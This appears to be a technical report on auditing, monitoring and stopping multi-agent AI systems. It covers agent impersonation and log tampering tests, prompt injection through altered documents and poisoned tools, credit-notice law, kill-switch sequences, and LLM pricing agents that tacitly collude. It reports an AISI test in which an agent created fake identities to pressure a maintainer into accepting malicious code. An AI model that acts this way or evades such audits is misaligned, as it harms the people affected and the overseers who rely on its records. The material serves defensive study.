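| Agents keep to their permitted routes | Two direct connections that avoid the relay; a forbidden route, message type or receiver | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
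| Every action is traceable to the right agent | Impersonating the reviewer agent; replaying an old request; sending without credentials | 200 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| Agents can't interfere with each other's work | Reading another component's mailbox; marking its messages as handled | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Audit data stays protected and no data leaves | Reading the ledger; connecting to the internet | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

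The totals for the original relay are lower because it used no credentials, so the attack without credentials did not apply to it.

The original relay blocked every attempt to bypass it or break its routing rules, but it accepted whatever sender name a message carried. When the worker sent a message under the reviewer's name, the relay checked the reviewer's permissions, delivered the message and recorded the reviewer as the sender in the ledger. Reading another component's mailbox left no entry, and the messages that the worker marked as handled looked like ordinary traffic. An investigator who relied on this ledger would have blamed the reviewer, and might have replaced its model while the compromised worker kept running.

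The hardened relay gives each agent a secret token and rejects any message whose sender doesn't match the token. It also refuses repeated requests, lets only the owner open a mailbox, keeps the ledger for the operator and removes the route to the internet. These changes took about 80 lines of code. When the relay refuses a request, it logs the name the agent claimed next to the name its token proves.

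The hardening added about 0.23 milliseconds to each handover and cut the relay's capacity by 8% when 16 senders used it at once. Agents in Connexin checked their mailboxes only every half-second, so a typical message took 265 milliseconds to arrive anyway.

The small experiment used two agents on one machine, synthetic messages, a scripted attacker and no language model, so it shows what a compromised agent could do but not how often one would do it. The 600 successes are better read as six design faults, because running the same script 100 times against the same software adds little information. The tests assumed that the relay was sound, and the tokens would not help against an attacker who could read the relay's traffic. A hospital can still look for the same six faults in its own system. Connexin's developers had missed them because their tests only checked whether the system worked as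 intended.

### When the software leaves something out

Even an honest relay can record only the messages that reach it. The record of what happened inside an agent's run usually comes from the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote this record in all of them.

These records sometimes have gaps even when nobody attacks the system. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

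The usual protection for a log is a *hash chain*. Each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. Nian and colleagues rank this above a log that only forbids deletion and below one with digital signatures. But a hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out a reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14, and all 28 records passed the hash chain's check.

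Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records either. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anything was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the intact ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the intact ones. A panel of human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the intact ones. The models were much better at naming the fault that the agent had worked on, which they did in 74% to 91% of runs. A convincing account of a run is therefore weak evidence that its record is intact.

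A separate program, which the harness could not control, logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Other software compared this log with the harness's own record. It treated anything found only in the outside log as an omission from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a change. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented or changed entries in 84 clean records.

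A lending bank could get much of this protection by logging calls at the enforcement point in front of its tools, since every call already passes through it. The bank would have to keep that log where the agents' harness can't write to it, and regularly compare it with the harness's own log. The model's supplier can provide a third record. In the experiment, the supplier's stored copies of 708 model calls matched the outside log exactly. Such copies would be most useful in a dispute where someone suspects the bank itself of changing the record.

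The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, and the outside log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. The delay may be small, since Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record of it. As of December 2026, common frameworks don't include the technique. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no established protection against tampering in the systems it reviewed, and no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action.

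*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a simpler design, in which one controlling component alone writes the log and makes exactly one entry for each decision. An auditor could follow such a log easily, but if the controlling component made a mistake, nothing outside it would reveal the error.

### What a US lender owes a refused applicant

How complete a record must be depends on the questions people will need to answer from it. For consumer credit in the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, determine some of these questions.

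*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender does not have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose that it used outside information such as a credit report, but that disclosure does not replace the reasons. If the lender refused because the report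 showed overdue debts, the notice has to mention the debts.

The reasons a lender gives must come from the factors it scored if it uses a scoring system, or from what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed if it uses a judgemental one. If an applicant passes a scoring stage and then fails a judgemental one, the reasons come from the second stage.

A language model that reads the file and decides fits neither description well. It works more like a judgemental system, but no person makes the decision. The record can show what the model received and which reasons it gave, but not that those reasons produced the decision. This is a serious weakness for a lender because the law requires the factors "actually considered".

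A lender can mostly avoid the problem by having agents collect the facts and a conventional scoring model decide. The official interpretation describes a way to derive reasons from a score by finding the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 18 for length of employment, while those who just passed average 35 and 20. Income is 15 points below average and employment only two, so income is the first reason. But if an agent misread the payslip, the notice would correctly name income as the reason while relying on a wrong income figure.

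The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires lenders to keep the application, the notice and any other recorded information used in the evaluation for 25 months after the notice, much longer than the EU's six-month minimum for logs. If a lender's computer decides mechanically from a set of entered items, the lender needs to keep only those items. This exception suits a scoring model but probably does not cover agents that read whole documents and pass summaries to each other.

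The duty to give reasons for denying credit remains in place, although some of the related guidance has changed. In 2023 the CFPB said that lenders using AI often couldn't rely on the sample checklist of reasons in Regulation B, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). The agency withdrew this guidance in May 2025. Its April 2026 amendments dealt with three other subjects, as Financial Services Perspectives (2026) explains, and did not change the notice rule.

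On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. It covers credit decisions but sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose when AI affects a decision, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant could then spot a misread payslip that even an accurate refusal notice would not reveal.

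### Agents that open credit accounts

Guda and colleagues describe one of the few production systems that had to meet these duties. It checks the identity of people who apply for a US consumer credit product, a process known as "know your customer". An orchestrator calls four sub-agents in a fixed order:

1. One verifies the applicant's identity document.
2. One retrieves data from a credit bureau.
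3. One checks which rules on bank transfers apply.
4. One determines whether the applicant needs extra verification.

The orchestrator combines their structured results into a recommendation to pass, refer or reject the applicant, with reasons. People handle the referred cases.

The earlier process combined fixed rules with manual review and handled about 100 cases a day, with a median time of two to three days. Reviewers worked across several systems and wrote free-form notes, so the lender could reconstruct the reasons for only some decisions. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to people, who completed them within a week.

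A referred applicant may therefore wait longer than the old median. Guda and colleagues give no times for the slowest cases under the old process, so these applicants could be better or worse off than before. They report on their own system, and the production records behind their figures are confidential. The agents' records satisfied the lender's internal reviews, but the researchers report no test by a regulator or court.

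### The five requirements and the reconstruction check

From this work, Guda and colleagues derived five requirements, which they call *invariants* because they must hold in every case:

- **Case number.** Every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision carries the same case number.
- **Least privilege.** An agent uses only the tools its role allows.
- **Current policy.** Every step that depends on a policy uses the approved version in force at that time.
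- **Redaction.** The model receives no raw documents or identifying details.
- **Reconstruction.** The case number alone is enough to recover the tools, policy, redaction and factors behind the decision.

Before an outcome takes effect, a *reconstruction check* tries to rebuild the decision from the log. Suppose the agents reject an applicant in case 5508. The log might look like this:

| Entry | Event in case 5508 |
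|---|---|
| 1 | Redaction completed |
| 2 | Policy retrieved: version 7, approved and in force |
| 3 | Model plans the steps from redacted data |
| 4–5 | Identity document check starts and finishes |
| 6–7 | Credit bureau request starts and finishes |
| 8–9 | Check of bank-transfer rules starts and finishes |
| 10–11 | Check for extra verification starts and finishes |
| 12 | Model decides from redacted data |
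| 13 | Decision: reject, because the address on the document differs from the bureau's |

The check collects every entry for case 5508 and confirms that their numbers have no gaps. It then looks for a valid policy, a redaction record for both model calls, at least one tool call and a decision. It also confirms that each agent was allowed to use its tool. Everything is there, so it returns "complete", and the lender can cite the mismatched address in the notice.

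If entry 7 were missing from the sequence, the check would return "failed". If there were no policy entry, it would return "incomplete". In both cases the rejection would not take effect, and a person would review the application.

Every entry carries the case number, so an auditor can check one case without searching the whole log. A lender with 500 applications a day and 20 actions in each would record about 7.6 million actions in 25 months, but the auditor would retrieve only about 20.

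Guda and colleagues prove that the check returns "complete" if and only if the case meets all five requirements. They show that each possible breach leaves a trace in the log, such as a gap in the numbers or a missing redaction record, and that the check tests for each of these traces.

### Where the theorem does not protect the lender

The proof is short because the five requirements are statements about the log. The theorem assumes that the log matches what happened, and ensuring that it does is harder than proving the theorem.

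The completeness guarantee depends first on every tool call and model call passing through the *gate*, the software that checks and records each one. Suppose a developer adds a script that fetches a second credit report directly, and the model uses that report to reject the applicant. The script's request never receives an entry number, so the sequence has no gap. The check returns "complete", although the log lacks the real reason for the rejection. Guda and colleagues regard such bypasses as the main way the guarantee would fail in practice.

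A lender can enforce this condition with network rules. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues confined each run to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. The lender would need to restrict every program that can affect a decision in the same way, including the developer's script.

The theorem also assumes that the log has a field for everything the check examines, that the permission system and policy store return correct answers, and that nobody can alter the log. Connexin's original ledger shows how a system can violate these assumptions and still pass its own tests.

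Guda and colleagues propose that audits also compare the factors in the log with those the policy would lead to, which would catch only some prompt injection. If hidden text made the model approve someone the policy would reject, the comparison would reveal it. But if the policy requires an income of $3,000 a month and an altered document raises the applicant's reported income from $2,000 to $4,000, the comparison would miss the attack because the policy would also prescribe approval.

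More generally, a complete record can describe a wrong decision. The check makes the error possible to investigate but does not reveal it.

Guda and colleagues have published code for the five requirements and the check, with tests that use synthetic data and cover faults such as a bypassed gate, an altered log entry and a hidden instruction. This code is separate from the production system, so the same-day results are not evidence that the check works at scale.

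### Keeping personal data away from the model

*Data residency* concerns where an organisation processes data and whether the law or its own rules allow that location. Agents make this harder to control because the model often runs on another company's servers, sometimes in another country. In the EU, sending a resident's unredacted financial data to a model outside the European Economic Area without a legal safeguard would break the GDPR's transfer rules.

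The credit system never sends raw documents to the model. Software inside the lender's controlled environment extracts only the fields that the identity check needs. A *redaction proxy* then removes identifying details or replaces them with tokens, such as "person 1" for a name. The table that links tokens to people never leaves the controlled environment. The extraction software and the proxy must also run in a permitted location because they handle the original data.

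This also gives hidden instructions fewer ways to reach the model, although an attacker could still place one in an extracted field. However, the model can't use information that the extraction software has no field for. If an applicant encloses a letter explaining a recent change of name, for example, a person may have to handle the case.

Guda and colleagues' claim that the model no longer receives personal data seems too confident for the EU. The lender can reverse the tokens, and the GDPR generally still treats tokenized data as personal for anyone who can reverse them. An unusual combination of employer, income and postcode might also identify someone without a name.

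In the published design, the log stores fingerprints of each tool's inputs and outputs, not the contents. A fingerprint can prove that a stored credit report is unchanged, but nobody can recreate the report from it. The lender therefore has to securely keep the reports and the token table used in redaction for as long as it may have to explain the decision.

### Three failures in the credit system

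In the most serious failure, the agents kept applying the outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score, and an automatic feed had delivered the new policy. But the new policy could not take effect until a person signed it off. The needless checks made in the meantime could count as an unfair practice under US consumer law.

The reconstruction check would not have caught this, because the old policy was still the latest approved version in the store. Guda and colleagues propose that when a new version arrives, affected cases should go to people until someone approves or rejects that version. They describe the sign-off step inconsistently, both as the cause of the delay and as part of the remedy introduced afterwards.

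The second failure was that nobody could match the logs of tool calls to cases, because none of the tools, which connect through MCP, had a field for a case number. The team had to add the field to every tool and test each one again. After that, internal auditors could rebuild the full chain of tool calls for any case. Adding the field when the tools were first built would have taken much less work, so a lender should require it in any tool it buys or builds.

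The third failure remains unsolved. The product required each applicant to have a mobile number and an email address for security codes. About one in nine legitimate applicants had only one that worked, often because they had lost access to an old email account. The lender considered a separate route for them but decided it would cost too much.

The reported results leave out applicants who were excluded at the start, because they never entered the system as cases. Of 100 applicants, about 11 would be excluded this way. Four in five of the remaining 89 got a same-day result, so the rate was not 80% but roughly 71% of all applicants.

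It is unclear what the lender owes the people it excluded. If they got far enough to count as applicants, Regulation B would probably require the lender to send them a notice. If a disproportionate number of them were older, for instance, they might once have argued that the requirement had an unlawful *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral rule harmed a protected group more than others. The CFPB stopped using that test under the federal credit law in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026), though state laws may still allow such claims. To detect such a pattern, the lender would have to count the people it turns away before a case begins, since even complete case records would omit them.

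## Monitoring, stopping and repairing agents in operation

Ordinary software monitoring would not have revealed the applicants the lender turned away either. Operations teams usually track whether servers are running, how fast they respond and how many requests fail. All these measures can look normal while agents do the wrong work. For instance, the credit agents that followed an outdated policy could still have sent valid requests and received prompt replies.

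A fault can also grow for some time before it affects the servers. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, a small flaw in orchestration makes agents repeatedly replan a task and hand unclear parts of it to each other. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until some steps fail, and agents invent results that other agents accept. Server monitoring would show the load but not the invented results.

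### An inventory of agents and their owners

An operations team first needs a *registry*, a list of every agent the organisation runs. In a May 2026 post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC advised that before connecting an agent to real systems, organisations should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The NCSC adds that these people need an incentive to intervene. An employee who expects to be blamed for stopping an agent unnecessarily, but not for stopping it late, will probably wait.

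An insurer's entry for a payments agent could name the owner and a deputy, and record the agent's purpose, its credentials, the sub-agents it may start and its network access. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists four levels of network access from the NCSC's later advice: unrestricted internet access, an approved list of destinations, access to the model's own service only, and no outside access.

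The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and denying access to any unlisted agent or key. An unlisted agent might be an employee's experiment or an intruder's program. The comparison can also reveal listed agents that no longer run but may still have valid credentials. Staff can't register short-lived sub-agents by hand, so the platform should add each one when it issues the sub-agent's identity.

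Unused agents need to be retired properly. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agents to the government's AI technical standard on 4 June. The agency warns in the introduction that failing to retire agents securely can lead to "lingering access". The addendum's retirement criterion covers an agent's processes, memory, tools and logs, but doesn't mention credentials. The main standard still applies and has its own part on decommissioning.

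The insurer should revoke the credentials first, because otherwise a process that restarts automatically could regain access. It should also be careful when applying the Digital Transformation Agency's criterion, which calls for removing or repurposing an agent's logs. A US lender, for example, may need to archive them for 25 months after refusing credit.

### Following one task across several agents

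A *trace* is a record of one task, made up of timed steps called *spans*. Each span identifies the step that started it, so software can draw the whole task as a tree. If a claim took 40 minutes to process, the tree might show that two agents passed it back and forth for 35 of them.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for this kind of data. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes its names for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow, planning, and executing a tool. The conventions also define how a trace continues when an agent calls a tool through MCP. This would have helped Guda and colleagues, who couldn't match tool calls to cases, but they would still have had to link each trace to a case number.

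OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the conventions as still in "Development". The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found no official release there as of 21 August. Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 already replaced the field *gen_ai.system* with *gen_ai.provider.name*. After an upgrade, an alert that searches for the old name would find nothing, and the team could wrongly assume that there were no problems. OpenTelemetry therefore tells developers of existing tracing software not to switch versions by default. An insurer can use the conventions now if it stays on a fixed version between planned upgrades and tests its alerts after each one.

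The insurer can collect much of this data at a *gateway*, a server that relays requests to models and tools. A gateway can record which model answered, how long it took, how much text it processed and what it cost. It misses planning and tool use inside the agent's own software, and any call that bypasses it, so the harness must also produce traces. Wang makes this point in an article for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway.

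Prompts and outputs often contain personal data, and the conventions leave them out unless the organisation chooses to include them. A trace may therefore show that an agent read a medical report but not what the report contained. That is usually enough to find a slow or repeated step, but the insurer needs the audit record to explain a wrong decision.

### Alerts on behaviour and spending

IMDA suggests three kinds of alert. The first uses fixed thresholds to catch events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls in a short time. The second uses statistical methods to look for unusual behaviour, and the third uses other agents to watch for inconsistencies. The Digital Transformation Agency adds alerts on delays and on the use of processors and *tokens*, the units of text by which model suppliers usually charge.

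Spending is easier to interpret when measured per completed case. Suppose the insurer's agents normally use 30,000 tokens per claim. If a storm doubles the number of claims, total spending should double. But a rise to 90,000 tokens per claim suggests that the agents are repeating work. The insurer also needs alerts on results, such as the average payment or the share of claims refused, because an agent that makes bad decisions while using a normal number of tokens won't trigger a spending alert.

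False alarms limit how much people can check. Suppose the agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them faulty, and the alerts catch eight of the ten but also flag 1% of the sound actions. Staff then receive about 108 alerts, only 7% of them real. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes more than three and a half hours, and by then any faulty payments may have gone out. IMDA recommends setting a response for each type of alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, serious ones can pause the agent until a person has reviewed them, and a catastrophic malfunction may require shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

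As Li's tests showed, the agents' own reports cannot reliably replace these checks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

### Changing and releasing agents

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompt, tools, policies and reference documents, so the insurer should give each combination its own version number. In one of IMDA's case studies, Cyber Sierra built agents to answer security questionnaires. Early in development, they gave inaccurate answers when the knowledge base contained expired documents. The company recorded each document's version and expiry date and used fixed rules to select current ones, rather than trying to make the agents better at spotting expired ones.

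IMDA advises organisations to define what triggers a review, such as a model update, a modified tool, worse performance or a new legal requirement. It suggests a light review for minor changes such as prompt refinements, and a full review for a new model or a change in autonomy. This seems risky for prompts, because a small edit such as deleting "ask a person if the account number has changed" could be expensive, and IMDA itself warns that small modifications can cascade. Choosing the level of review by what the change could affect would be safer.

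The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend being able to return to an earlier version that worked. But restoring an old prompt doesn't repair half-finished cases or remove false information that the faulty version saved to memory. The insurer therefore needs copies of the memory from before each release and a record of which version handled each claim. It should also check that the supplier still offers the old model.

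Gradual release limits how many cases a faulty version can reach. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding assistants in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. At first it limited them to its own employees and to less critical systems, and didn't allow them to connect to outside tools through MCP. During this phase it built central logging and tested a controlled way to use approved MCP servers. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. It also found that constant approval requests burdened users, so it let them choose sandboxes where agents could run some commands without asking.

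Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC's interim advice from August suggests starting to run agents during office hours, when more people are available to watch them. Organisations can move to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

### Four ways to stop

People often use "kill switch" for four different actions:

| Action | What it does | What it can leave behind |
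|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | Prevents that agent from taking its next step | Sub-agents that keep working |
| Revoke its authority | Makes other systems refuse its credentials, once they learn of the change | A running process, and credentials it has passed on |
| Halt the group | Stops every agent's process | Valid credentials, and requests that outside systems have already accepted |
| Reverse finished actions | Repairs some of the effects | Anything that nobody can undo |

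Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately, and that this may require more than stopping the AI process. Organisations should also be able to cut the agents' network access and their connection to the model. Cutting off the model prevents new decisions, but a program an agent has already written and started could keep sending payments until it loses network access.

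Suppose the payments agent has 600 approved claims to pay. At 18:00 it gives 200 to each of three sub-agents, with payment tokens that last 15 minutes. Each sub-agent pays ten claims a minute. At 18:10, after 300 payments, an alert shows that several claimants' account numbers changed that afternoon, and the operator pauses the payments agent.

The payments continue because the sub-agents already have their lists and tokens. Without further action, the sub-agents would make another 150 payments before the tokens expired at 18:15, and more if they could renew the tokens themselves. Revoking the payments agent's token might not stop the sub-agents either, if the payment service doesn't check tokens with the server that issued them.

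At 18:11 the operator notices that the total has reached 330. A sound response would be:

1. **Block the payments.** The operator tells the enforcement point in front of the payment service to refuse all requests from the group. This works at once, whatever the agents do.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** The operator cancels the tokens of all four agents and prevents the server from issuing new ones.
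3. **Halt the group.** The operator stops all four processes and preserves their memory and logs for the investigation.
4. **Find out what happened.** The insurer has confirmations for 327 payments. It looks up the other three by their keys and finds that two went through. It has therefore paid 329 claims and not paid 271.
5. **Reverse only the wrong payments.** Twelve payments went to altered accounts. The insurer asks its bank to recall them, which may fail if someone has already withdrawn the money. Reversing the whole batch would take money from 317 people who were entitled to it.
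6. **Resume from the corrected list.** The insurer still owes 283 claimants: the 271 it had not paid and the 12 whose money went elsewhere. Those 12 payments need new keys, because the payment service would treat the old ones as repeats and refuse to pay again.

If the operator had blocked the payments at 18:10 instead of pausing one agent, 30 fewer would have gone out. The agent's registry entry could include the instruction to block payments, so that nobody has to work it out during an emergency.

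### When a sudden stop does harm

An insurer is right to stop a claims agent first and investigate afterwards, because most claimants can wait a day for their money. But stopping a hospital agent that forwards urgent test results to doctors could leave a dangerous result unread. Stopping an agent that screens payments for fraud would either block every payment or let them all through unchecked, depending on how the developers connected it.

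Stopping is the safe choice if a delay does little harm, or if someone else can take over in time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an agent stop and escalate to a person when it is uncertain. They also recommend *graceful degradation*, which means keeping some functions running when others fail. For example, the payments agent could keep checking claims and preparing lists while the enforcement point refuses all payments.

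A team can also stop giving the agents new cases and let them finish their current ones. This avoids half-completed work and suits a planned update or a minor fault. It is a poor response to a suspected hijacking, because it gives the attacker more time.

Manual processing works as a fallback only if staff can do the work. At five minutes each, the 283 claims would take about 24 hours of staff time. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to perform critical processes after agents take them over. The insurer should have staff occasionally process some claims by hand and count how many they complete.

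### Investigating and recovering from failures

The outdated policy in the credit system is a useful example from production because no attacker was involved and nothing crashed. An operations team could have found the fault before internal audit did if it had been alerted to any new policy that had waited more than a day for approval. Correcting the policy would not have helped applicants who had already given up, so recovery should include finding them.

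In a security test by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer noticed the malicious code and refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access during the test and found no evidence that the test caused harm. The NCSC's August advice followed AISI's report, according to the accountancy body ICAEW.

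The incident is weak evidence of how often a payments agent would behave this way. It is relevant to operations teams because the targeted project's maintainer blocked the code. Outsiders may be the first to notice a misbehaving agent, and they need to know whom to contact. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy to attribute, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages.

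The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to write and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. They recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. To find the cause, they suggest examining the whole system, including its people and controls, rather than looking for one faulty component. In the insurer's case, the investigation would cover how the account numbers changed, why the payments agent accepted them, and why the operator's first action left three sub-agents running.

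### Where the official advice differs

The three governments' texts have different purposes. Singapore's framework is voluntary advice for any organisation. The Australian addendum tells government agencies what they "must" and "should" do. The NCSC's advice is a blog post from 20 August that formal guidance will replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

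Government guidance differs most clearly on how closely people must watch agents. The addendum from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires a person either to approve actions or to observe the system and intervene when necessary, with real-time monitoring. IMDA's framework also allows people to audit agents only afterwards. The NCSC describes agents that run without human review, but recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses. Dayos's help-desk agent fits IMDA's framework but would probably not satisfy the Australian addendum, because its simplest repairs get only a biweekly audit of selected records.

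The NCSC's position has also changed somewhat. In May it joined the other cyber agencies in advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk work. Its August advice includes controls for higher-risk work, which suggests it now expects some organisations to use agents for it.

The NCSC gives the most concrete advice on stopping agents because it names the connections to cut. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to plan for kill switches and fail-safes such as automatic rollback, but leaves each agency to set the minimum technical requirements. IMDA's advice on monitoring distinguishes a temporary halt from termination. Neither that advice nor the addendum's criteria on fail-safes, monitoring and retirement specify the sequence for pausing, revoking, halting and reversing, or a maximum time for any of these steps. The insurer has to set its own time limit, and can test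 it by stopping a simulated batch halfway and counting the payments that still go out.

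## Agents from different organisations, and who is liable

The insurer could block the payments because it ran every agent involved. It would not have that control over agents run by a hospital, a supplier or a customer. If one of those agents caused a loss, the insurer might be unable to stop the agent or find out what had happened, and contracts and courts would have to settle who pays.

### Three tiers of governance

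Reid and colleagues sort systems by the least governance that any two of the interacting agents have in common:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent.
- **Federated governance.** Agents from several organisations interact under rules that all of them have accepted, such as a contract or a marketplace's terms.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet on public infrastructure, and nobody has authority over all of them.

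The table gives two failures for each tier, with some of the controls.

| Tier | Failures | Controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | An error passes from one agent to the next; agents agree on a wrong answer | Handovers with set fields; a check of the result against the original task; a mix of models | The deployer |
| Federated | An agent makes a deal its owner did not authorise; pricing agents keep prices high | Human approval of large deals; agreed definitions; cooling-off periods; monitoring of the whole market | The deployer can require approval, but the participants or the platform must provide the rest |
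| Open | One party poses as many; a corrupted tool spreads instructions to strangers' agents | Limits on what an agent can reach and spend; identities tied to verified people; signed tools | The deployer can limit its own exposure, but the rest needs public infrastructure |

The framework's main claim is that with each tier, deployers are less able to put the necessary controls in place themselves. For example, collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents take part, so a company that restrains its own agent loses money while the others continue to collude. Only a rule that binds every seller removes that disadvantage.

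The deployer still decides whether to connect its agents to those of other organisations, but it can move up a tier by accident. A bank may think its group is internal until a customer sends a personal agent to the bank's website. An agent can also leave the agreed environment by following a link from another company's agent. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) advises organisations to agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points before their agents interact.

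In the open tier, it can be hard to find a person or organisation to make an agreement with. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Some other dangers in this tier are still hypothetical. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents taking over shared infrastructure at scale.

### Failures that no single agent commits

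A *cascade* can spread between companies that have no dealings with each other. In one of the framework's examples, many agents use a tool on a community server, and an attacker adds hidden instructions to the tool's output. The instructions spread through agents' summaries, as they can within one group, but here they reach many companies. Each company sees only a small anomaly, such as one unexpected request. Fewer agents would receive the instructions if publishers signed their tools and the server's operator could quickly withdraw a bad one.

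*Correlated behaviour* can occur without an attacker or a faulty message. Suppose thousands of personal agents look for the cheapest home insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and they all switch to it. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, so they all move to the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. Every agent has done what its owner asked, but the insurers can no longer predict how many customers they will have.

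The usual comparison is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes. According to Nugteren, a single sell order set off self-reinforcing trades by several algorithms and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual system malfunctioned. The claim that no system malfunctioned is true only in a narrow sense, because the official inquiry found that the program behind the order adjusted its speed to trading volume and ignored the price.

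An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange helped end the 2010 crash, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The pause worked because it applied to everyone. AI agents that shop for insurance on hundreds of separate websites have no exchange that could pause them all. But people change insurers much more slowly than programs trade shares, which leaves time to react. The 2010 programs also followed fixed rules, so the crash is weak evidence of how language models would behave under the same pressure.

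### Pricing agents in simulated markets

In *tacit collusion*, sellers keep prices high by reacting to each other's prices, without communicating. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula that determined demand. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

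| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data made high prices harder to sustain, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Adding a third seller made prices worse for customers, so a regulator can't assume that adding a competitor will solve the problem.

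Real sellers often use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets with four sellers and measured their profits on a scale from 0% (normal competition) to 100% (monopoly profit). Collusion should be difficult here. If all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round, but one that undercuts the others could earn 0.34 and leave them with 0.08 each.

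Even so, when all four sellers used the same model, they reached 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would make with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT gained nothing, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Markets that mixed models were, on average, about as collusive as those that used a single model, and only the market with one seller per model was significantly better for customers.

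The model that pushed prices up in mixed markets earned the least of the three collusive models, because the others charged slightly less and took its customers. A law that penalised only the seller who raised the price would therefore miss the sellers who gained most. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

The information a company gives its agent can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they saw rivals' prices and a full market history. When agents saw only summaries of their own results, prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who checked only the model and its prompt would miss this effect. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.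 Competition law generally requires an agreement between sellers, and these agents made none.

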